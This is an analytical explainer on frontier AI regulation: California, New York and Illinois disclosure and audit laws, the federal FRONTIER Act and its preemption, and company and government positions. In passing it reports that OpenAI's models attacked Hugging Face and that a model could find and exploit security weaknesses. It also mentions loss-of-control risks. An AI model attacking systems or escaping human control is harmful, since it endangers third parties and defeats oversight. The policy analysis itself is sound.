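The first, that the required disclosures will achieve the stated goal, produces the specification gap mentioned earlier. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its training data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist who wants to know whether it includes her novel would need a way to search the data for a particular text. Shen and colleagues found no existing policy that requires one. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their personal information has a similar problem.

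The second assumption is that companies will comply because the law requires it. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it or set a standard format for disclosures. The most likely way to enforce it is through the unfair competition law that California is using against OpenAI, and that law's maximum penalty per violation is low. Honest disclosure, however, could give copyright owners evidence for a much larger claim, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than obeying it. Outsiders can rarely prove what a model learned from, since a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

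The third problem is that even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. If every leading developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get, customers have no better company to choose. Companies can also respond in unintended ways. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame was less risky for companies than leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources in no useful order.

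SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, names an enforcer and sets higher penalties than AB 2013, which covers training data. An auditor can also check a safety test more easily than an outsider can reconstruct a data set. But the first assumption is also a problem for SB 53, because the summaries the law requires don't have to show whether a developer's safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

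Shen and colleagues recommend keeping disclosure but giving each rule one clear goal, a standard format and an agency with the money to enforce it. They also recommend writing disclosures for experts who can interpret them for everyone else.

### Have the new laws changed anything?

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect companies' practices or actual risks. They suggested the answer might not come quickly because outsiders had rarely assessed whether companies followed their safety frameworks, there were no standardized external audits, and too few incident reports existed to show whether safeguards worked. Researchers also lack good measures of how severe and common the risks are, so they would struggle to show that a law had reduced them.

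Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new compliance documents for SB 53, but no published study seems to have measured whether the laws have made companies test models more carefully or build stronger safeguards.

The best later evidence addresses the narrower question of whether companies tell readers what they have changed in their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how firm it was. Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions, but a reader relying on those accounts could not have identified 64% of the material changes in those eight. For about half of these unidentifiable changes, the accounts mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed, and they did not mention the rest at all.

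Google DeepMind had a threshold for a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and the dates, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies were also less likely to disclose changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Their accounts failed to identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments were in the weaker direction, but the share falls to just under half when the many new commitments are included. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these announcements may just be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

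The share that readers couldn't identify was 60% in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterward. The comparison covers only three revisions before and five after, mostly by different companies, so it doesn't show that the law made things worse. Of the two companies with revisions in both periods, Google DeepMind's share fell from 75% to 48%, while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. Claude models also did most of the coding, including for Anthropic's own documents, and no second person checked it independently. Still, the figures suggest that the duty to justify changes hasn't produced a large, general improvement.

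xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Whether xAI owed a justification under SB 53 depends on whether the document is its framework under the law, and on the meaning of "material modification", which the law doesn't define.

Zhu argues that the law is wrong to require a justification when a company changes its framework, because a company can explain why it made a change without saying exactly what it changed. Zhu would instead require companies to list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment, or to publish a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. For the one revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy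 showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts did not identify two of them.

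## Which companies, governments and groups back which version?

A chief executive can praise transparency in general, endorse a particular bill, or endorse one bill while lobbying for another that would weaken it. Outsiders can learn much more from an endorsement of a bill than from general praise, because a bill sets out what a company must do and what happens if it doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed at least one of the three state laws. Anthropic now wants far stricter rules, while OpenAI wants state rules to lead to a single federal system. The White House has mostly favored voluntary arrangements.

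### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

In mid-2025 the US Senate was considering a draft that would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no federal law required them to.

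Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out that July what such a standard should contain. It would apply only to the largest developers, with a cutoff of perhaps $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These companies would have to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of misaligned models acting on their own;
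- certify that they were following it;
- publish a system card when they released a model, and update it if they substantially revised the model.

Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic expected this ban to bring existing whistleblower laws into play.

The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is five times as high as Anthropic's example. Anthropic's spending test would also have covered a laboratory that spent billions but sold very little, while SB 53 treats such a laboratory as a smaller developer. In most other ways SB 53 is stricter. It requires incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, neither of which was on Anthropic's list, and it bans false statements about risks as well as about the company's compliance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, accepting legal duties it hadn't proposed.

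Anthropic's proposal included no outside audit. Anthropic argued that tests of AI models go out of date within months, which would make rigid government standards counterproductive. It also wanted a law to stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures, and it thought the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether to regulate further.

### Amodei's proposals of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had decided that disclosure wasn't enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to require tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

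His proposal of November 30 goes further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before they began training it and before they used it internally, as well as before release. They would publish serious incidents.
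2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that the government licenses, would test and audit the developers. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
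5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

Under the 2025 proposal, the developer whose filter blocked only 60% of dangerous biology requests would have published a summary of its tests and could then have released the model. Under the 2026 proposal, a government agency or a licensed organization would test the model, and the authorities could stop its release and also keep the company's own researchers from using it.

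The public wouldn't necessarily learn more under Amodei's proposal. Companies would have to publish serious incidents, but they could give sensitive risk information to evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) explains. This resembles the European approach, in which the regulator sees most of the evidence.

The 2026 proposal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier warning about rigid government standards. A regulator could revise its tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute, which would help if the law left the details to the regulator. But someone would still have to decide how good a biology filter must be, and that remains unsettled in the science of testing. Amodei seems to have concluded that the danger has grown faster than the tests have improved, and that the government can't wait for better ones.

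He also thinks voluntary promises are too weak. He welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic itself plans to test a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require. A company acting alone can't expect its competitors to wait with it, which is a reason to prefer a law but also shows how much competition still limits Anthropic.

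Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards in most areas and let states pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

### Would these rules mainly help Anthropic?

Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was responding to an earlier essay, from September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. He questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

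Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, makes a harsher version of the argument. It says the organizations likely to conduct the evaluations have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, its founders and its investors, so government rules would give Anthropic's associates power over its competitors.

A company's motives don't settle whether a rule is good. A waiting period for much more capable models would first delay whichever company was ahead, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic. The concern about evaluators' funding is more serious. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the ban might not cover an evaluator whose main donor has also invested in the developer. The problem would be smaller if government agencies did the testing themselves, as Amodei's proposal allows. If they licensed outside organizations instead, the licenses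 would need strict rules on who funds those organizations.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders plan legislation to permanently prohibit superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees with him on liability and on leaving states free to act on frontier models, but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate."

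Critics who want to ban superintelligence wouldn't necessarily oppose disclosure, since they need to know which companies are close to building it. But a published framework wouldn't satisfy them, because a company could accurately describe its plans to build superintelligence and then carry them out.

### OpenAI and harmonized rules

OpenAI has most consistently asked for one set of rules. In August 2025, a month before SB 53 passed, it wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the code. Its proposal would have saved companies from documenting the same work twice, but the public might not have gotten the reports that SB 53 now requires at release, because companies send most of the detail to the AI Office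 under the European code. SB 53 doesn't treat signing the European code as compliance with state requirements.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois liability bill. Fortune (2026) describes the bill as protecting frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would also cover cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. PPC Land reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses.

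An OpenAI representative also warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that could cause friction without improving safety much. She accepted that state laws could work if they helped move the country towards harmonized federal rules. Her complaint is fairly weak against the three frontier laws, because one framework can probably satisfy all three states.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations said good transparency legislation shouldn't offer "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune, that bill would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and created a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies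 say they want to reduce catastrophic risk, but they disagreed about whether a developer should be liable for a catastrophe.

OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the bill that Illinois enacted, and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws," according to Crowell & Moring. The endorsement is a substantial commitment because SB 315 is the only one of the three laws with an outside audit. It is also consistent with OpenAI's wish for uniformity, since the rest of the bill closely follows the other two laws.

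Despite the endorsement, OpenAI proposed preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, in a governance framework it published in mid-2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the framework specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the organizations that would assess models. Policymakers would have to create most of these. If Congress displaced the state laws before the federal system existed, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. OpenAI's lobbyists have since backed parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

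### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed the call for a slower pace in Amodei's September 2026 essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei published his five legislative principles more than two months later, so their support for the essay doesn't commit them to embedded evaluators with legal backing or to a 60-day wait. Common Dreams describes his November proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

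Microsoft, which like Google had signed the EU code, also signed the Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026. Google did not.

Meta refused to sign the EU code and didn't sign the Paris Call. Yet after Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. Praise for a law that has already passed is weak evidence of support, but Meta evidently objected less to publishing summaries under California's law than to the European code.

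xAI has gone to court over two state laws. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, the law on training data, arguing that the required disclosures would expose its trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. It also sued Colorado over a 2024 law that required developers to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems. The federal government joined xAI's side, and the state repealed the law before it took effect, according to Akerman, a law firm.

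Colorado replaced its 2024 law, which required risk management programs and impact assessments, with a less strict one. AI Central's *Free to Build* reports that the new law relies on disclosure, a right to human review of important decisions and enforcement by the attorney general. xAI opposed disclosure in California, but its lawsuit in Colorado, along with political pressure, helped bring about the switch to the new law.

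### Investors and trade groups

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI startups, criticized SB 53 when Newsom signed it. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups but was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI. He argued that this could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies.

SB 53's thresholds address much of this concern by sparing startups most or all of its disclosure duties. The concern is stronger for rules that require outside approval, because if only a few organizations were qualified to assess models, a new company could run out of money waiting for approval. Amuse on X makes this argument about the FRONTIER Act but acknowledges that the bill's heaviest duties would apply only to very large developers.

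Andreessen Horowitz also helps fund political campaigns through Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another backer. The committee favors a national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman backed the committee as an individual, so his support doesn't show that OpenAI opposed the RAISE Act. Still, he was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a disclosure law a few months before OpenAI endorsed a similar law in Illinois.

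The trade group TechNet objected to Illinois's audit as too subjective but could not stop it. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, Akerman reports. Governor JB Pritzker said the law made Illinois a national leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth," according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The vote is better evidence of agreement than Pritzker's phrase, which would appeal to almost anyone, because legislators from both parties accepted a specific text with penalties.

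### Encode, Secure AI and the Midas Project

Encode, an advocacy group founded by young activists, and Secure AI sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's outside sponsors usually help draft it and campaign for it. Secure AI also worked on the Illinois law. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, wants adequacy assessments, and the group supports compliance audits as a step towards them.

The Midas Project has contributed mainly by looking for violations, as SB 53's supporters hoped outsiders would. Its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex gave advocates a practical reason to want more detailed frameworks and outside auditors.

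These groups and Anthropic have supported some of the same laws, and Amodei's 2026 proposal brings him closer to Wisor's position. But an advocacy group can press for stronger rules without having to follow them, whereas Anthropic, by supporting a blocking power, accepts that a regulator might delay Anthropic's own product.

### The White House and voluntary review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," which asks frontier developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central calls this a reversal of the administration's hands-off approach and says it was reportedly prompted in part by Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in computer security. The order came two days before a bipartisan House draft on AI governance, according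 to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's summary. But a company can decline a request for access, and it can release the model regardless of what officials find. The arrangement also doesn't give the public a report.

An earlier draft of the order reportedly contained a 90-day review period. The White House shelved that draft in May after lobbying by Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, AI Central reports. If the account is accurate, Musk helped defeat a longer review about four months before he agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down. The two positions are compatible if he thinks companies, rather than the government, should set the pace, but harder to reconcile if he wants rules that bind his competitors.

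Amodei said in June that the order should have made testing mandatory. On September 14, Trump dismissed the companies' requests for regulation and called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax," according to WLRN. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

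Staffing may limit even voluntary review. The federal center that evaluates AI models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The House draft would give the federal center $100 million a year.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together on November 9, 2026, to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists three groups of signers:

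- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four non-profit organizations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but Japan isn't on the Canadian government's list.

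The developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to create ways to shut the models down and to strengthen their internal oversight. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks.

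The most useful promise for outsiders may be a public repository of test results in a standard format, which could provide the comparable figures missing from today's system cards. But the promise covers only results that aren't sensitive, and a company might well argue that a biology filter's weaknesses are sensitive.

All of these commitments are voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that France's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The signers agreed to strengthen early warnings and incident reporting, but they will only study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that such promises had failed before without regulators to follow up on them.

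Apart from the repository, the Paris Call adds little to the duties that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI already have in Europe. It might change more for a company such as Japan's Sakana AI, if Sakana isn't already subject to similar rules. However, some of the most important governments and companies declined to sign, and the Paris Call gives nobody the power to make them take part.

### The Manchester Compact

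Britain wants a broader agreement than the Paris Call. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027. If every member signed, the compact would include the United States and China, the two biggest gaps in the Paris Call.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

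The second and third guardrails are close to what supporters of the state laws want, but so far they are only goals, with no definition of an incident, no deadline for companies to report one, and no rules on what an expert may see. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations.

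Burnham hopes to secure an agreement at a summit in November 2027 but acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Trump's position makes a binding agreement unlikely. He might more readily accept a voluntary one, since his own order also relies on companies' cooperation.

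### Positions by measure

The table covers positions that these actors have stated or acted on, so an actor missing from a row may still have a view. An actor that endorsed a bill containing the measure counts as supporting a law, even if it would have preferred to drop some of the bill's other provisions.

| Measure | Supports as law | Supports as voluntary practice | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
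| Published safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports | Anthropic (SB 53); OpenAI (SB 315); Encode and Secure AI (SB 53); California, New York and Illinois | Paris Call signers, for public risk information and early warnings; the UK | Andreessen Horowitz (SB 53) |
| Outside audits or evaluators inside the company | Anthropic; OpenAI (SB 315); Secure AI; Illinois | Anthropic, which already works with embedded evaluators; the White House Accord | TechNet (SB 315's audit) |
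| Outside testing of models | Anthropic | The White House, for up to 30 days before release; Paris Call signers; the UK | Musk and Zuckerberg, reportedly, for a 90-day review |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Anthropic; Casar and Sanders, who want a permanent ban on superintelligence | Anthropic, which has delayed training its next model | President Trump, who rejects strong regulation |

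## Would a federal law in the United States raise or cap the states' rules?

The three state laws bind developers unless Congress preempts, or overrides, them. A federal floor would set minimum duties and let states require more, while a federal ceiling would stop states from adding to the federal requirements.

Illinois's yearly audit requirement, for example, begins in 2028. Suppose Congress required large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to hire auditors. If the federal law were a floor, Illinois could still require the audit. If it were a ceiling, a developer could refuse the audit, Illinois's Attorney General couldn't seek a penalty, and no federal audit would replace it.

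A federal law could raise the states' rules and cap them at the same time. If Congress required stricter audits than Illinois does and barred states from going further, developers would face more scrutiny than they do now.

### Preemption with little in return

The first attempts to override state AI laws offered few federal rules to replace them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

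President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days.

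On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's topics as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, a list that doesn't include catastrophic risk.

The administration has also opposed a Utah disclosure bill much like California's. The bill, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in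 the state Senate.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that combined preemption with federal duties for frontier developers. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would preempt state law only in return for "the strongest possible federal standard." Without such a standard, she said, preemption was just a moratorium.

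The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the three frontier laws and AB 2013, California's law on training data, among the laws affected. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return and check whether the law was working.

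Preemption drew most of the opposition. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, rejected any preemption of states' power to regulate AI development. The consumer group Public Knowledge also opposed the draft, as did a bipartisan group of 203 state legislators, who asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

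Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. NetChoice, another trade group, liked the general effort but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets. OpenAI's proposal for federal preemption had come out two days before the draft, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

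### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. The table compares the two versions. Details of the bill come from its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and details of the draft come from Roll Call's account and the *Section-by-Section Summary* by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

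| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compliance audit | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Independent auditor, once a year |
| Adequacy assessment | All large developers | Only the largest |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |
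| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Supervising office | Existing federal AI center, with $100 million a year | New Under Secretary of Commerce, with no stated budget |
| State laws displaced | Those regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Preemption ends | After three years | Never |

The July bill displaces fewer state laws but displaces them permanently. Congress would no longer have the deadline that Trahan had defended in June.

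### What the July bill would require

A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. These thresholds cover some companies that have only light duties under the state laws. The $400 million company in the earlier example, which would not have to disclose its model's simulated break-in, would be a large developer under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A laboratory with almost no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, no matter how much it spent.

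Large developers would publish a framework covering much the same subjects as in California. Unlike California's law, the federal law would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company might no longer be able to comply by describing weak security for its model weights. The Under Secretary would also define which changes to a framework need a public justification, which SB 53 leaves unclear.

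Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. Unlike the state laws' penalties, this one would also apply to smaller developers.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. The list of incidents looks like California's without the requirement of death or injury. Stolen model weights would count even if nobody had used them, and so would "loss of control of such model." *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four triggers require no harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 23 at the latest, three days after its staff made the connection, if the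 models were above the computing threshold.

The annual compliance audit copies much of Illinois's wording but covers less. A federal auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework, while an Illinois auditor also checks the company's transparency reports and public statements about catastrophic risk. The federal auditor could therefore ignore an exaggerated public claim about a biology filter, as long as the filter met the framework's target.

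### Verifiers who judge whether safeguards are good enough

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that response was adequate.

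This goes beyond disclosure because the verifier has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. For the company whose filter blocks 60% of dangerous biology requests, a verifier would have to decide whether that rate achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

The bill considers mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier estimated that the weak filter left a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths, and that the model's medical research would save 500 lives. On a plain reading, the filter would pass, even if a cheap improvement could remove most of the risk. A more useful model could therefore pass with weaker safeguards. The test also requires estimates that nobody can currently make with much confidence.

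Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors this approach. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he argues that licensing verifiers keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets assessments change with the technology. The bill's weakness is that it doesn't expressly require a company to carry out a verifier's recommendations after a bad assessment, though it does penalize a company that doesn't hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report. Regulations might fill this gap, because the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

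ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, though it credits the bill with letting the government intervene. A verifier who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The Secretary could also act without a referral, but only against a present or impending catastrophe, so a model whose only problem was inadequate safeguards could stay on sale.

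People harmed by a model could sue verifiers only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license, so a lot depends on the official who grants it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office." It also notes that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

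### Which state duties section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) prohibits states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The prohibition probably covers duties already in force. A state could argue that these aren't "new," but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The table gives the likely effects of the July text.

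| State rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal risk | Displaced |
| Incident reports | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Probably displaced |
| Bans on false statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably survive |
| AB 2013, on training data | Probably survives |
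| General laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | Survive |

The federal ban on false statements is much narrower than the state bans. It covers only statements in a release report, and only if the developer knows they are false or misleading. If a federal law overrode the state bans, a misleading blog post about catastrophic risk would no longer break any frontier AI law. California could still use its unfair competition law, as it is doing against OpenAI.

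State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident and audit reports, and could sue developers for federal penalties. California would lose the power to enforce SB 53 but might see more evidence than it does under SB 53.

The timing is harder to defend, because for up to a year no American law would require a developer to have a public safety framework. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the states' framework rules would lapse at once, since the bill sets no later date for preemption. But developers would have until July 1, 2028 to publish federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The largest developers might not need a verifier until 2029, because that duty begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier.

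### Who changed position in July

Public Knowledge changed its position the most. It had opposed the June draft, but after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, it called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)," according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for audits, also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that leaves out opponents, though several of the groups it quotes had reservations.

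ARI welcomed the changes but still objected to the loss of whistleblower protections and to permanent preemption that would begin before the verifiers were ready.

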